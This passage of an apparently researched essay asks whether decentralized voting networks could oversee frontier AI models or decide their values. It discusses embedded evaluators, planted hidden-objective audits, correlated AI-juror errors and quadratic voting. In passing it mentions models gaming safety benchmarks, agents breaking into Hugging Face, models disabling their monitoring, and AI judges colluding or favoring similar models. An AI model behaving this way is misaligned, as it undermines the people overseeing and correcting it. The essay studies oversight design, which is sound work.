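Wen and colleagues treat UMA's rulings as correct, so these figures don't measure how often UMA was wrong. DeepSeek's answers differed from 27 rulings, and either could have been wrong each time. The sample also seems to include questions that token holders never voted on, because the researchers required only one challenge, after which a second proposal can settle the question without a vote. If many of the rest were simple cases of "too early", we could learn little from 90% agreement about the disputes in which voters' bets matter most.

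Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, avoids UMA's rulings but has a similar limitation. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the one Kalshi had used to settle the bets. By that measure, the best combination of three models answered 83.4% of 1,189 Kalshi questions correctly. Neither study checks UMA's rulings against independent ground truth, and nobody appears to have published one that does.

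To estimate whether voters' bets make UMA's rulings less accurate, researchers could give a few hundred disputed questions, along with the evidence available at the time, to people who have no bets and don't know how the votes ended. If these readers nearly all agreed on an answer, a different ruling from UMA would probably be a mistake. If they split, the question had no clear answer, and the bettors' real complaint would be about its wording. Researchers could then compare UMA's mistakes in markets where voters had large bets with its mistakes in other markets.

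## Could such a network oversee frontier models?

UMA's voters can look up most of what they need because news reports and blockchain records are public, but most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. A voting network could judge such models only if its members had access to that evidence, either because companies granted it or because a law required it.

### Who checks frontier models now

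In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

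Those removals can be large. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees for an assessment published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers this.

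A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused to supply the missing material because it could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A network of pseudonymous voters has little chance of seeing evidence that was withheld from elected legislators.

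In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is studying whether models secretly work against their developers, while Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behavior. The table compares three of the arrangements, using the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

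| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Confidential details, but not the whole report |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential details, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
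| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Non-public details, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo has similar rights to explain the limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the project so much that Apollo may be unable to reach a definite answer.

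The companies therefore choose their own evaluators, and may also pay them. METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, although they use computing that the companies supply. Anthropic does pay Accenture, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

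Congress may take the choice away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it called for independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Separately, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

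All three bills rely on appointed officials, so a voting network would most likely have to work for those officials or advise them. Its usefulness would depend on which parts of their job it could do well.

### Four decisions

Oversight includes at least four kinds of decision: checking a test result, accrediting evaluators, judging whether a company may release a model, and ordering an emergency stop. The table gives a rough assessment of each.

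| | Test result | Accreditation | Release | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Yes, by repeating the test | Partly, from later work | Usually only if harm follows | Partly, from later investigation |
| Speed of feedback | Days | Months or years | Years, or never | Days or weeks |
| Past cases | Many, and a body can create more | Few | Few | Almost none |
| Need for secrecy | Moderate | Low to moderate | High | High |
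| Conflicts of interest | Developers and rivals | Evaluators judge competitors | Developers, rivals and investors | Developers, rivals and investors |
| Value of a corrupt decision | Usually low | High, because it affects later reviews | Possibly billions of dollars | High |

#### Checking a test result

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 100 dangerous tasks, but the model completed 10 of them. If a network's members repeat 20 of the tasks, chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. They will have their results within days, and members who do this often will build a useful record of accuracy.

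A vote adds little here, because one member can prove the mistake by repeating the test and showing the result. Reputation would be more useful for deciding who runs the tests. UMA's list of approved proposers works in much the same way, and it reduced incorrect proposals without changing who votes. The main obstacle is access. Members need the model and the test questions, and a developer could train its next model on any questions that leaked.

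Repeating a test also doesn't show that it measures the right thing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark because it learned in training to satisfy that benchmark. A thousand members could repeat such a test, get the same good result every time, and learn nothing about how the model behaves outside it.

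#### Accrediting evaluators

A network could use evaluators' records to help decide whose work to trust, but there are few evaluators to compare. OpenAI lists four and Anthropic lists three, with METR on both lists, so there are six in total. If a network let these organizations vote on one another, each would be judging competitors for the same contracts, or colleagues whose support it might need later.

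Evaluators can also gain from pleasing the companies they study. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. That refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have reason to avoid an embarrassing finding. An official who must disclose investments and wait before joining a company seems better suited to this decision than a vote among evaluators. The official could still use the evaluators' accuracy scores as evidence.

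#### Judging a release

Release decisions produce too few clear outcomes to build a track record quickly. If a body reviews ten frontier models a year and one in twenty is dangerous, it will see about one dangerous model every two years. It would need about 15 dangerous models, or 30 years of reviews, to distinguish an evaluator who spots 90% of them from one who spots 60%. Even this estimate assumes that someone eventually identifies every dangerous model, including those the body blocked.

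Informed reviewers can also disagree when no later event will show who was right. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome will fit both views, so a network that scored reviewers on it could not distinguish between them.

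Reviewers also cannot judge a release from the finished model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. For example, testing only the final version could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reviewers would have needed to see how the agents behaved much earlier.

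METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026 examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A network could hardly distribute such models to thousands of voters. It could give a few members access and have the rest vote on their report, but those votes would add little evidence.

A developer can also gain a lot by corrupting a release decision. If early release is worth $1 billion to the developer and ten votes make a majority on the panel, it could bribe ten members with $50 million each and keep half the gain. Buying a token vote may cost even less, as the attack condition shows, because the buyer can resell the tokens.

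#### Ordering an emergency stop

The network may have to stop a frontier model within minutes or hours. Uniswap's full governance procedure takes 23 days, and UMA's voters need two days to submit and reveal one set of votes. Some DAOs can act faster, but Beanstalk's rule for immediate action let an attacker with a flash loan take its assets.

A small group of named officers is better suited to this job. Suppose any one of five officers can order a stop, and each has an 80% chance of recognizing an emergency, independently of the others. At least one will recognize it 99.97% of the time. If three have to agree, that falls to 94%. Letting any one officer order a stop also causes more false alarms. If each officer has a 1% chance of wrongly ordering a stop in a given month, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 5%, compared with about 0.001% under the three-officer rule.

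It makes sense to let one officer stop a model briefly and require several to extend the stop. Rivals and investors could profit even from a short stop, so the officers would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. A larger network could review the decision later, when more evidence was available and voters had time to read it.

### What Bittensor's validators measure

Bittensor is the closest existing example of a network that votes on AI, although its participants judge the quality of work rather than safety. It consists of many "subnets", each for one kind of task, such as generating text or predicting prices. Miners supply the output, and validators score it. The validators' stakes determine how much their scores count, and the network pays both groups in tokens.

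The scoring rule, called Yuma Consensus, limits how far validators can favor a miner that others don't. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a subnet's stake, and think a miner should get 8%, 5% and 2% of the rewards. The network caps each score at the highest figure that validators with at least half of the stake meet or exceed. Only the first validator, with 40% of the stake, gave 8%, but the first two, with 75%, gave at least 5%, so the network cuts the first validator's figure to 5%. Validators whose scores it cuts tend to earn less.

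This stops a minority from overpaying its friends, but it also discourages a validator who has noticed something the others missed. The first validator would lose money even if the miner deserved 8%. The protection disappears if one party has most of the stake. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined all 64 subnets active at the time. They found that stake and rewards were highly concentrated, and that rewards depended much more on stake than on the quality of people's work. Sun founded FLock, another decentralized AI project, so the study isn't entirely disinterested, but it uses public blockchain data that others can check.

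Lui and Sun suggested capping stakes at the 88th percentile, so that any stake above that level would add no influence. In their tests on past data, this increased the number of wallets that would have to collude to control a typical subnet. Large holders could still get around the cap by splitting their stake across several wallets.

Validators can also avoid the work of scoring by copying. Scores on the blockchain are public, so a validator can calculate the last round's consensus and submit it. Bittensor's documentation acknowledges that a copier can earn more than honest validators, because the copied consensus is often closer to the next consensus than one validator's independent scores. Copying is hard to count because a copied score looks the same as an honest score that happens to agree.

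Bittensor hides validators' scores for a while so that other validators can't copy them immediately. This works if miners' performance changes quickly, because old scores become a poor guide. If the best miners stay the same for months, a validator can still do well by copying old scores. The equivalent shortcut in a safety review would be to call every model safe. Hiding votes would not prevent this if most past models have been safe, because reviewers could guess the likely answer from that record.

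Scoring output is also much easier than judging safety. A validator can ask a miner to predict tomorrow's price and check the answer the next day. If the validator gets one score wrong, the miner earns too much or too little for a short time, and later scores can correct it. A safety reviewer has to judge how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

Even a long series of good results leaves much uncertainty. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. A model that people use a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't recognize them. Bittensor can tolerate a thousand bad answers, but a single failure by a frontier model could help someone release a pathogen.

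### Giving votes to AI models

AI models could do some of the reviewing themselves. A network could test a new AI reviewer on hundreds of old cases in a day, whereas a human newcomer might need years to build a record. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, which proposed caps and decay for networks of AI agents, also proposed making influence depend on past conduct.

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed using AI for a different purpose, to help DAO members who don't have time to study every proposal. Each member would have a personal AI model that learned their preferences from their writing, conversations and instructions, then voted for them. If an important question came up and the member's preference was unclear, the model would prompt them for an answer. Buterin opposed letting AI govern in people's place.

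That plan could raise turnout and make votes reflect more people's wishes. It helps less with factual questions about safety, because learning someone's preferences doesn't show whether another AI system is dangerous. A member who knows nothing about pathogens gains no useful evidence when a model votes according to their opinion. If the personal model instead does its own research, its accuracy matters more than its owner's preferences.

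#### A record for each version

In a test of AI jurors on 99 disputes, decisions differed between models and between versions of the same model. A network therefore couldn't simply transfer one version's good record to the next. It would have to test each new version much as it would test a newcomer.

Ninety-nine cases also leave a wide margin of error. If a model decides 90% of them correctly, its true accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which corresponds to log-odds weights from 1.6 to 2.8. The test set has to stay secret too, because a model trained on the answers would score higher than its true accuracy warrants. Developers update their models several times a year, so a network would need a steady supply of new cases.

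#### When the whole panel has the same blind spot

Different AI models can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

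Suppose a panel has nine AI jurors, each right 80% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 98% of the time. Now suppose they all make the same mistake in 15% of cases, and their mistakes in the rest are independent and just frequent enough to keep each juror's accuracy at 80%. The majority is then right only 85% of the time, and adding another hundred jurors with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

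A unanimous vote would be especially misleading. If all nine jurors agree, the log-odds formula gives odds of 4⁹, or about 262,000 to 1, that they are right. The true odds in this example are 3.3 to 1, because the cases that all nine get wrong also produce unanimous votes. Their unanimous verdicts are right 77% of the time, slightly less often than a single juror's verdicts across all cases.

The same problem would affect Buterin's personal voters if most of them ran on a few companies' models. Ten thousand people could give their AI voters different instructions, and all the voters could still misread the same technical report. An attacker could change thousands of votes at once without bribery if one misleading passage in a report fooled the underlying model.

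AI voters may also be biased toward models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A developer's model should therefore not vote on that developer's next model, and a network should also check how similar models from different companies are. Peer prediction may not help, because it can reward models that deceive together.

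For now, using AI models to find evidence is safer than counting their votes. If a model finds a transcript in which another model disables its monitoring, people can read the transcript and judge it themselves, no matter how many AI voters missed it.

### An illustration: evaluators scored on planted cases

A network could avoid waiting decades for real disasters by creating cases with known answers. Organizers would train a hidden dangerous behavior into some models, leave others unaltered, and ask evaluators to tell them apart. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only use the model from outside, did not.

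In this invented panel, six verified evaluation groups have each examined 40 planted cases, half of them dangerous. The network weights each group by the log-odds formula, again adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to its record. No group can have more than 30% of the total weight. Evaluator Q cannot vote because it has a contract with the developer of the model under review.

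| Evaluator | Planted cases right | Weight | Weight after cap | Verdict on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 37 of 40 | 2.25 | 1.59 | Dangerous |
| Q | 34 of 40 | 1.61 | – | Recused |
| R | 31 of 40 | 1.16 | 1.16 | Safe |
| S | 31 of 40 | 1.16 | 1.16 | Safe |
| T | 28 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Dangerous |
| U | 26 of 40 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Safe |

With equal votes, "safe" wins by three to two. With uncapped weights, "dangerous" wins by 3.05 to 2.91. With capped weights, "safe" wins by 2.91 to 2.39. But if wrongly releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one, approval needs a lead of 2.30. The panel then blocks the release under all three counts, so the required lead matters more in this case than the choice of weights.

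#### Where the panel helps

If the scores are accurate, the five voting evaluators make independent mistakes, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, equal voting is right about 90.4% of the time. The uncapped weights raise this to 92.7%, and the capped weights to 92.5%. The cap therefore lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points while making the panel less dependent on P.

The cap also makes bribery slightly harder. With the required lead of 2.30, P can block any release alone, so a developer with a dangerous model would have to win P over. If P took a bribe, R and any one of the others could still block the model. Without the cap, R and U together could not block it, so R would need the support of S or T.

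The panel would also have a useful record after one set of cases, rather than after 30 years of releases. A regulator could use that record to find evaluators who do little better than chance. Since the members would be known, the regulator could also require recusals, which UMA doesn't do.

#### Where it fails

The scores measure how well evaluators find dangers that the organizers thought of. Suppose the planted models all have hidden goals, but the new model is dangerous only when it works with hundreds of copies of itself inside the developer's systems. If none of the five evaluators tests for this, they will all vote "safe", and their capped weights will imply odds of about 200 to 1 that the model is safe.

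Evaluators might also learn to recognize planted cases instead of dangerous models in general. If the organizers trained every planted model the same way, the method could leave traces that real dangerous models don't have. Someone would have to vary the methods and keep the answers secret, and, as with spot checks, a developer would have good reason to influence that person.

Good tests would take a great deal of work. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Forty cases on that scale would take each evaluator more than 20 person-years, so planted cases would have to be much smaller than real reviews. An evaluator that was good at short puzzles might then get a large voting weight in real reviews, which are a very different job.

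Recusal would be difficult too, because few groups have the necessary experience. METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says these companies have given it access and tokens for using their models. A rule disqualifying evaluators who accept such help would stop METR from reviewing any of the five, but without one, evaluators would still depend on developers for access. A regulator could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to provide access and by paying evaluators from a common fund, but it would need legal powers that a voting network doesn't have.

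## Could such a network decide what values AI should follow?

Organizers can score safety evaluators on planted cases with known answers, but there is no agreed answer to how a model should handle a religious dispute. Without one, organizers can't measure the competence that the log-odds formula converts into weights. A network could still score its members, for example on how often they agreed with past decisions, but that score would only measure how closely their values matched those of earlier majorities.

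Paying people to answer honestly doesn't settle which values AI should follow. The Bayesian Truth Serum might encourage people to say what they really want from a model, but one person's sincere preference for blunt answers is no more correct than another's for gentle ones. Even if a few people did know the right values, Estlund would deny that this gave them the right to rule.

### Separating means from ends

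Expertise still matters for part of the decision. People choose rules for an AI model to achieve certain ends, such as helping users, preventing harm and respecting adults' choices. A good record of predicting consequences is a reason to give someone more weight in judging how well a rule serves those ends, but it gives them no extra authority over how much each end matters, because that is a question about values.

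Suppose a company has to decide whether its model should tell people how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Doctors estimate that for every million people who ask, a direct answer would prevent 30 accidental overdoses but help four people harm themselves on purpose. These figures are invented, but researchers could compare real estimates of this kind with hospital records, and a network could give more weight to doctors whose estimates had been close. People who accept the same estimates could still disagree about whether the model should answer, and no medical finding could show that either side was mistaken. Someone who counts all harms equally would let it answer, while someone who thinks a model must never help a person harm themselves would have it refuse, whatever the ratio.

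In practice, estimating outcomes is harder to separate from judging values. The doctors counted overdoses but not the frustration of adults whom the model refused to answer, so they made part of the value judgment by choosing what to count. A public panel could reduce this problem by listing the outcomes that matter before the experts estimate them, then voting after seeing the estimates.

Political questions are harder still. If a user asks whether their country should admit more immigrants, economists can estimate the effects on wages and taxes, but they have no special authority on how much migrants' welfare should count relative to citizens'. The company also has to decide whether its model should give an opinion, describe several views or decline to answer. An experiment could measure how far each kind of answer shifts users' opinions, but it couldn't settle whether it is wrong for a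 model to shift them, because that is a question about values.

Someone also has to decide which questions are about facts and which are about values, and that person has a good deal of power. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question that no popular vote should decide, but a movement that dislikes the evidence could call it a matter of values. A company could describe its preferred level of risk as a technical finding, so that only its engineers get a say. A reasonable test is to ask whether any amount of data would settle the disagreement, though people with an interest in the outcome will dispute the answer too.

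### How quadratic voting counts strong preferences

If nobody's values deserve extra weight for being more accurate, equal votes are the natural starting point. But equal votes don't show how much people care. Under quadratic voting, each person receives a budget of tokens, and casting *v* votes for an option takes *v*² tokens. The first vote takes one token, the second three more and the third five more, so people can express a strong preference, but each extra vote uses more of their budget than the last.

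Suppose 80 people mildly prefer one rule for a model and spend 4 tokens each on it, while 20 people care a lot about a different rule and spend 25 tokens each.

| Method | Votes from the 80 | Votes from the 20 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 80 | 20 | Majority's rule |
| One vote per token | 320 | 500 | Minority's rule |
| Quadratic voting | 160 | 100 | Majority's rule |

Quadratic voting gives the minority more influence than one vote per person would, but less than one vote per token would. The 20 could still win, but each would have to spend more than 64 tokens.

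The tokens measure how much people care only if everyone starts with the same number. Suppose 20 of 100 people hold 4% of the tokens each and the other 80 hold 0.25% each. With one vote per token, 13 of the large holders have 52% of the votes and can outvote the other 87 people. Quadratic voting reduces the large holders' advantage. If everyone puts all their tokens on one option, a large holder gets only four times as many votes as a small one, despite having 16 times as many tokens. A majority then takes at least 21 people, compared with 51 if everyone had the same number of tokens.

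### The Inclusive.AI experiments

Two experiments on a platform called Inclusive.AI let people vote on an AI model's behavior using methods borrowed from DAOs. Participants discussed an example of a model's output with an AI chatbot, then with one another, and then voted through Snapshot. The researchers randomly assigned them to quadratic or ordinary weighted voting, and to equal tokens or a split in which 20% of people got 80% of the tokens.

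For the first experiment in *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, half in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They focused on people from the Global South and people with visual impairments because AI developers often overlook both groups. Participants looked at a picture the image generator DALL-E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO" and considered how the model should handle stereotypes. They could keep the model as it was, let it use more information about the user, have it track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific tags to requests.

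In the second experiment in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues showed GPT-4's summary of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate to 114 Americans who use AI tools. The options were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyze the speakers' emotions. The table shows the average share of tokens people gave to the leading option and to one other option in each experiment. The figures for the first experiment cover 102 people.

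| Voting method and tokens | Images: track preferences | Images: use more user information | Debate: more facts | Debate: analyze emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 32% | 16% | 43% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 34% | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 32% | 25% | 39% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 30% | 28% | 40% | 24% |

In each experiment, the same option came first in all four groups. In the first, the voting method affected how people spread their tokens (*p* = 0.02), mainly because those with quadratic votes gave less to "use more user information". The distribution of tokens made no significant difference (*p* = 0.63). In the second experiment, support for more facts ranged from 33% to 43%, but with about 29 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

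These averages count each person equally, however many tokens they had, so they don't show who would win under the 20/80 split. In the first experiment, different arrangements reportedly produced different winners. That could easily happen in groups this small. In a group of 30 with a 20/80 split and one vote per token, six people hold 80% of the tokens, and four of them can outvote the other 26.

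The experiments provide better evidence about how people felt about the voting. In the first, people rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale, and those with equal tokens were much less worried about unexpected results. In the second, equal tokens raised people's ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points. But the group with quadratic votes and unequal tokens gave the voting process the highest average rating in that experiment, 4.17 out of 5. The researchers tested many separate ratings, so some of the smaller differences probably arose by chance.

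Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalized people more influence than one person, one vote would have. Neither experiment included a one-person, one-vote group for comparison, so the results can't support this claim.

The second experiment illustrates the difficulty of giving experts more votes on values. The researchers also interviewed ten journalists, who emphasized emotion and narrative and criticized the AI summary for leaving out the debate's conflict and drama. The public wanted clear facts and a neutral tone. If the journalists had received most of the votes, the emotional analysis might have won. They know more about reporting debates, but that doesn't show that users should want a dramatic summary.

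Neither vote was binding on any developer. OpenAI helped fund the second study, and some participants doubted that any company would implement their choices.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A network's decisions can also depend on who supports a proposal, not just how many people do. The largest example is Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X originally used a simple majority rule. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X switched to a "bridging" algorithm on 28 February 2022, which shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

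The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for numbers that best explain all the ratings, using this equation:

predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *iᵤ* is how lenient rater *u* is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are *fᵤ* and *fₙ*. The rater tends to like the note if these have the same sign and dislike it if they have opposite signs. The note's helpfulness after adjusting for everyone's viewpoint is *iₙ*. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if *iₙ* is above 0.4 and *fₙ* is between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, and X doesn't ask about their politics.

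Suppose *μ* is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient or strict, and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5. If 90 people from the first camp rate a note helpful and 10 from the second rate it not helpful, *iₙ* = 0.3 and *fₙ* = 1 fit the ratings exactly. The note stays hidden even though 90% of raters found it helpful. If everyone in both camps rates it helpful, *iₙ* is 0.8 and *fₙ* is 0, so the note appears. The real algorithm also penalizes large values, so its figures would be somewhat smaller.

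#### Earning standing by agreeing

Community Notes also keeps a record of each rater. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), since September 2022 raters' scores have risen when their ratings match a note's final status and fallen when they don't. Newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes, and writers lose that right if at least three of their last five notes are rated not helpful. As with UMA's voters, the record measures agreement with the outcome rather than accuracy.

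The researchers found signs that this made people conform. The share of raters in the smaller political camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their political alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The weaker correlation could mean that they were guessing what the majority would say or that they had become fairer judges.

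Other results are better explained by conformity. Relative to other raters, those in the smaller camp reduced the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points. The share of posts whose first note ended up rated helpful rose from about 6% to 20% on uncontroversial topics but only from 6% to 13% on controversial ones. X also relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about that time, and Alimohammadi and colleagues say the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

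One proposal is to give more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they usually disagree with the majority. The method predicts each rating from an equation and gives more weight to people whose actual ratings tend to be closer to the predictions. This reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28% and the average error by 6%. The method would protect consistent dissenters, but it would also favor people who always support their own side, because they are very predictable too. In a decision about values, it would reward steady opinions whether or not they were wise.

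#### Which notes appear

The evidence on accuracy is fairly encouraging, but coverage is much worse. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program in several languages, cites research suggesting that in at least some subjects, notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published only 8.3% of notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. It also cites an estimate that 74% of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed it.

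Community Notes on X are most likely to appear on subjects where people already agree. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) examined 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each. X had published 27% of those about scams but only about 7% of those about immigration or elections. Some published notes later disappear, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that ratings from people with differing viewpoints help explain why.

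The system can also be manipulated. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether once about 12% of raters consistently marked them down. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. The study tested only the core of the algorithm, and X has since added defenses. Some of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

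### What broad agreement leaves out

A similar algorithm could choose rules for an AI model. People would rate proposed rules, and a rule would take effect only if people who usually disagree with each other approved of it. That would make it hard for one political movement to impose its values.

However, X can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, whereas a model must respond somehow when a user asks about abortion, even if only by declining to answer. If no proposed rule won broad agreement, the developer's existing rule would stay in force, so the developer would still decide the hardest questions.

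Broad agreement can also exclude minorities whose concerns don't follow the main political divide. Sharma and colleagues describe an outcry when Be My AI, a service that describes pictures to blind people, wouldn't describe any that showed people's faces. Sighted people on the left and right might well agree that such a rule protects privacy. A bridging algorithm would count that as agreement across a divide, even if most blind users objected, because the two camps it compares are left and right.

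Community Notes already seems to miss one important disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters also differ along a second line, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided them little on this second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the rejected notes may have been less helpful. But because the algorithm places each person on a single line, it can't record that people on one side of the second divide liked a note.

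A network that tracked more divides would still have to decide how many of them a rule's support must cross. If a rule needed support from both sides of every divide, very few rules would pass. If support across any one divide were enough, a rule could pass over the objections of nearly everyone on one side of another divide. For a minority as small as blind users, a guaranteed hearing or a veto over rules that affect them directly might work better than any general formula, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify.

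### What AI companies have asked the public

In practice, AI companies have asked the public for advice but made the final decision themselves. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles called a constitution, which the model uses to judge and improve its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public propose principles and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not be the only people who decide how models behave. Allen and colleagues report that the model Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. Lower bias is a useful result, but it is only one consequence of the principles and doesn't show that they were the right ones.

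OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. The participants largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI deferred some of the resulting proposals and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

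This survey had more effect than either Inclusive.AI vote, since it changed a document that OpenAI uses. But OpenAI wrote the original rules, turned the disagreements into proposals and chose which to adopt. People who react to a company's draft may approve of most of it and still want something that isn't in it.

Companies still decided what values their AI should follow in 2026. In January, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes as a 79-page statement of the company's intentions. It is far longer than the 2023 version, which drew on sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) writes that no formal democratic oversight shaped the constitution or its equivalents at other companies. OpenAI's *Our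 approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in public feedback, including collective alignment, but OpenAI doesn't have to act on that feedback.

### A council that chooses constitutions

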